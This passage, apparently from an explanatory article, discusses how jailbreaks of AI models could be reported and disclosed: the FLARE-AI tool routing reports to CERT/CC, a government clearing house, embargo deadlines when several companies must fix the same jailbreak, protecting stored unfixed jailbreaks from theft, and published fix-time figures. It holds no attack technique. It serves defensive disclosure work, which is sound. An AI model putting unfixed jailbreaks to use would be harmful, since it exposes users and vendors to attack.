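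Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other American universities built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool. It sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, which doesn't belong to any AI company. Companies can choose whether to engage with these reports, so CERT/CC can tell xAI about a jailbreak, for example, but can't make xAI fix it.

The government clearing house is the hardest to assess. Anthropic has promised to take part in it and describes it as a place for government agencies to share cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic separately promises to notify officials about significant jailbreaks, which suggests that the clearing house may handle only ordinary software flaws. If the government extends it to jailbreaks, researchers will want to know whether intelligence agencies can keep a report for their own use.

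A clearing house would also need a rule for slow companies. Suppose a jailbreak works on five companies' models, and each company has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five finish in time is about 33%. If the clearing house waits for everyone, the slowest company determines the publication date, but publishing sooner exposes that company's model to attack. The clearing house could first name the company that missed the deadline and publish the method later, which would put pressure on the company without immediately helping attackers.

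Holding everyone's unfixed jailbreaks would make the organisation a valuable target for thieves. It could reduce the risk by deleting full prompts once the affected companies had copies, and by limiting each employee's access to the cases they were handling. It would also need to be independent enough to publish figures its funders disliked.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want those figures to include how many jailbreaks people report for each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. The clearing house could easily add how often different people reported the same jailbreak. No company has published that number, which would help in deciding how long an embargo should last. If a second report of some kind of jailbreak usually arrived within two weeks of the first, a 90-day embargo on that kind would be hard to defend.
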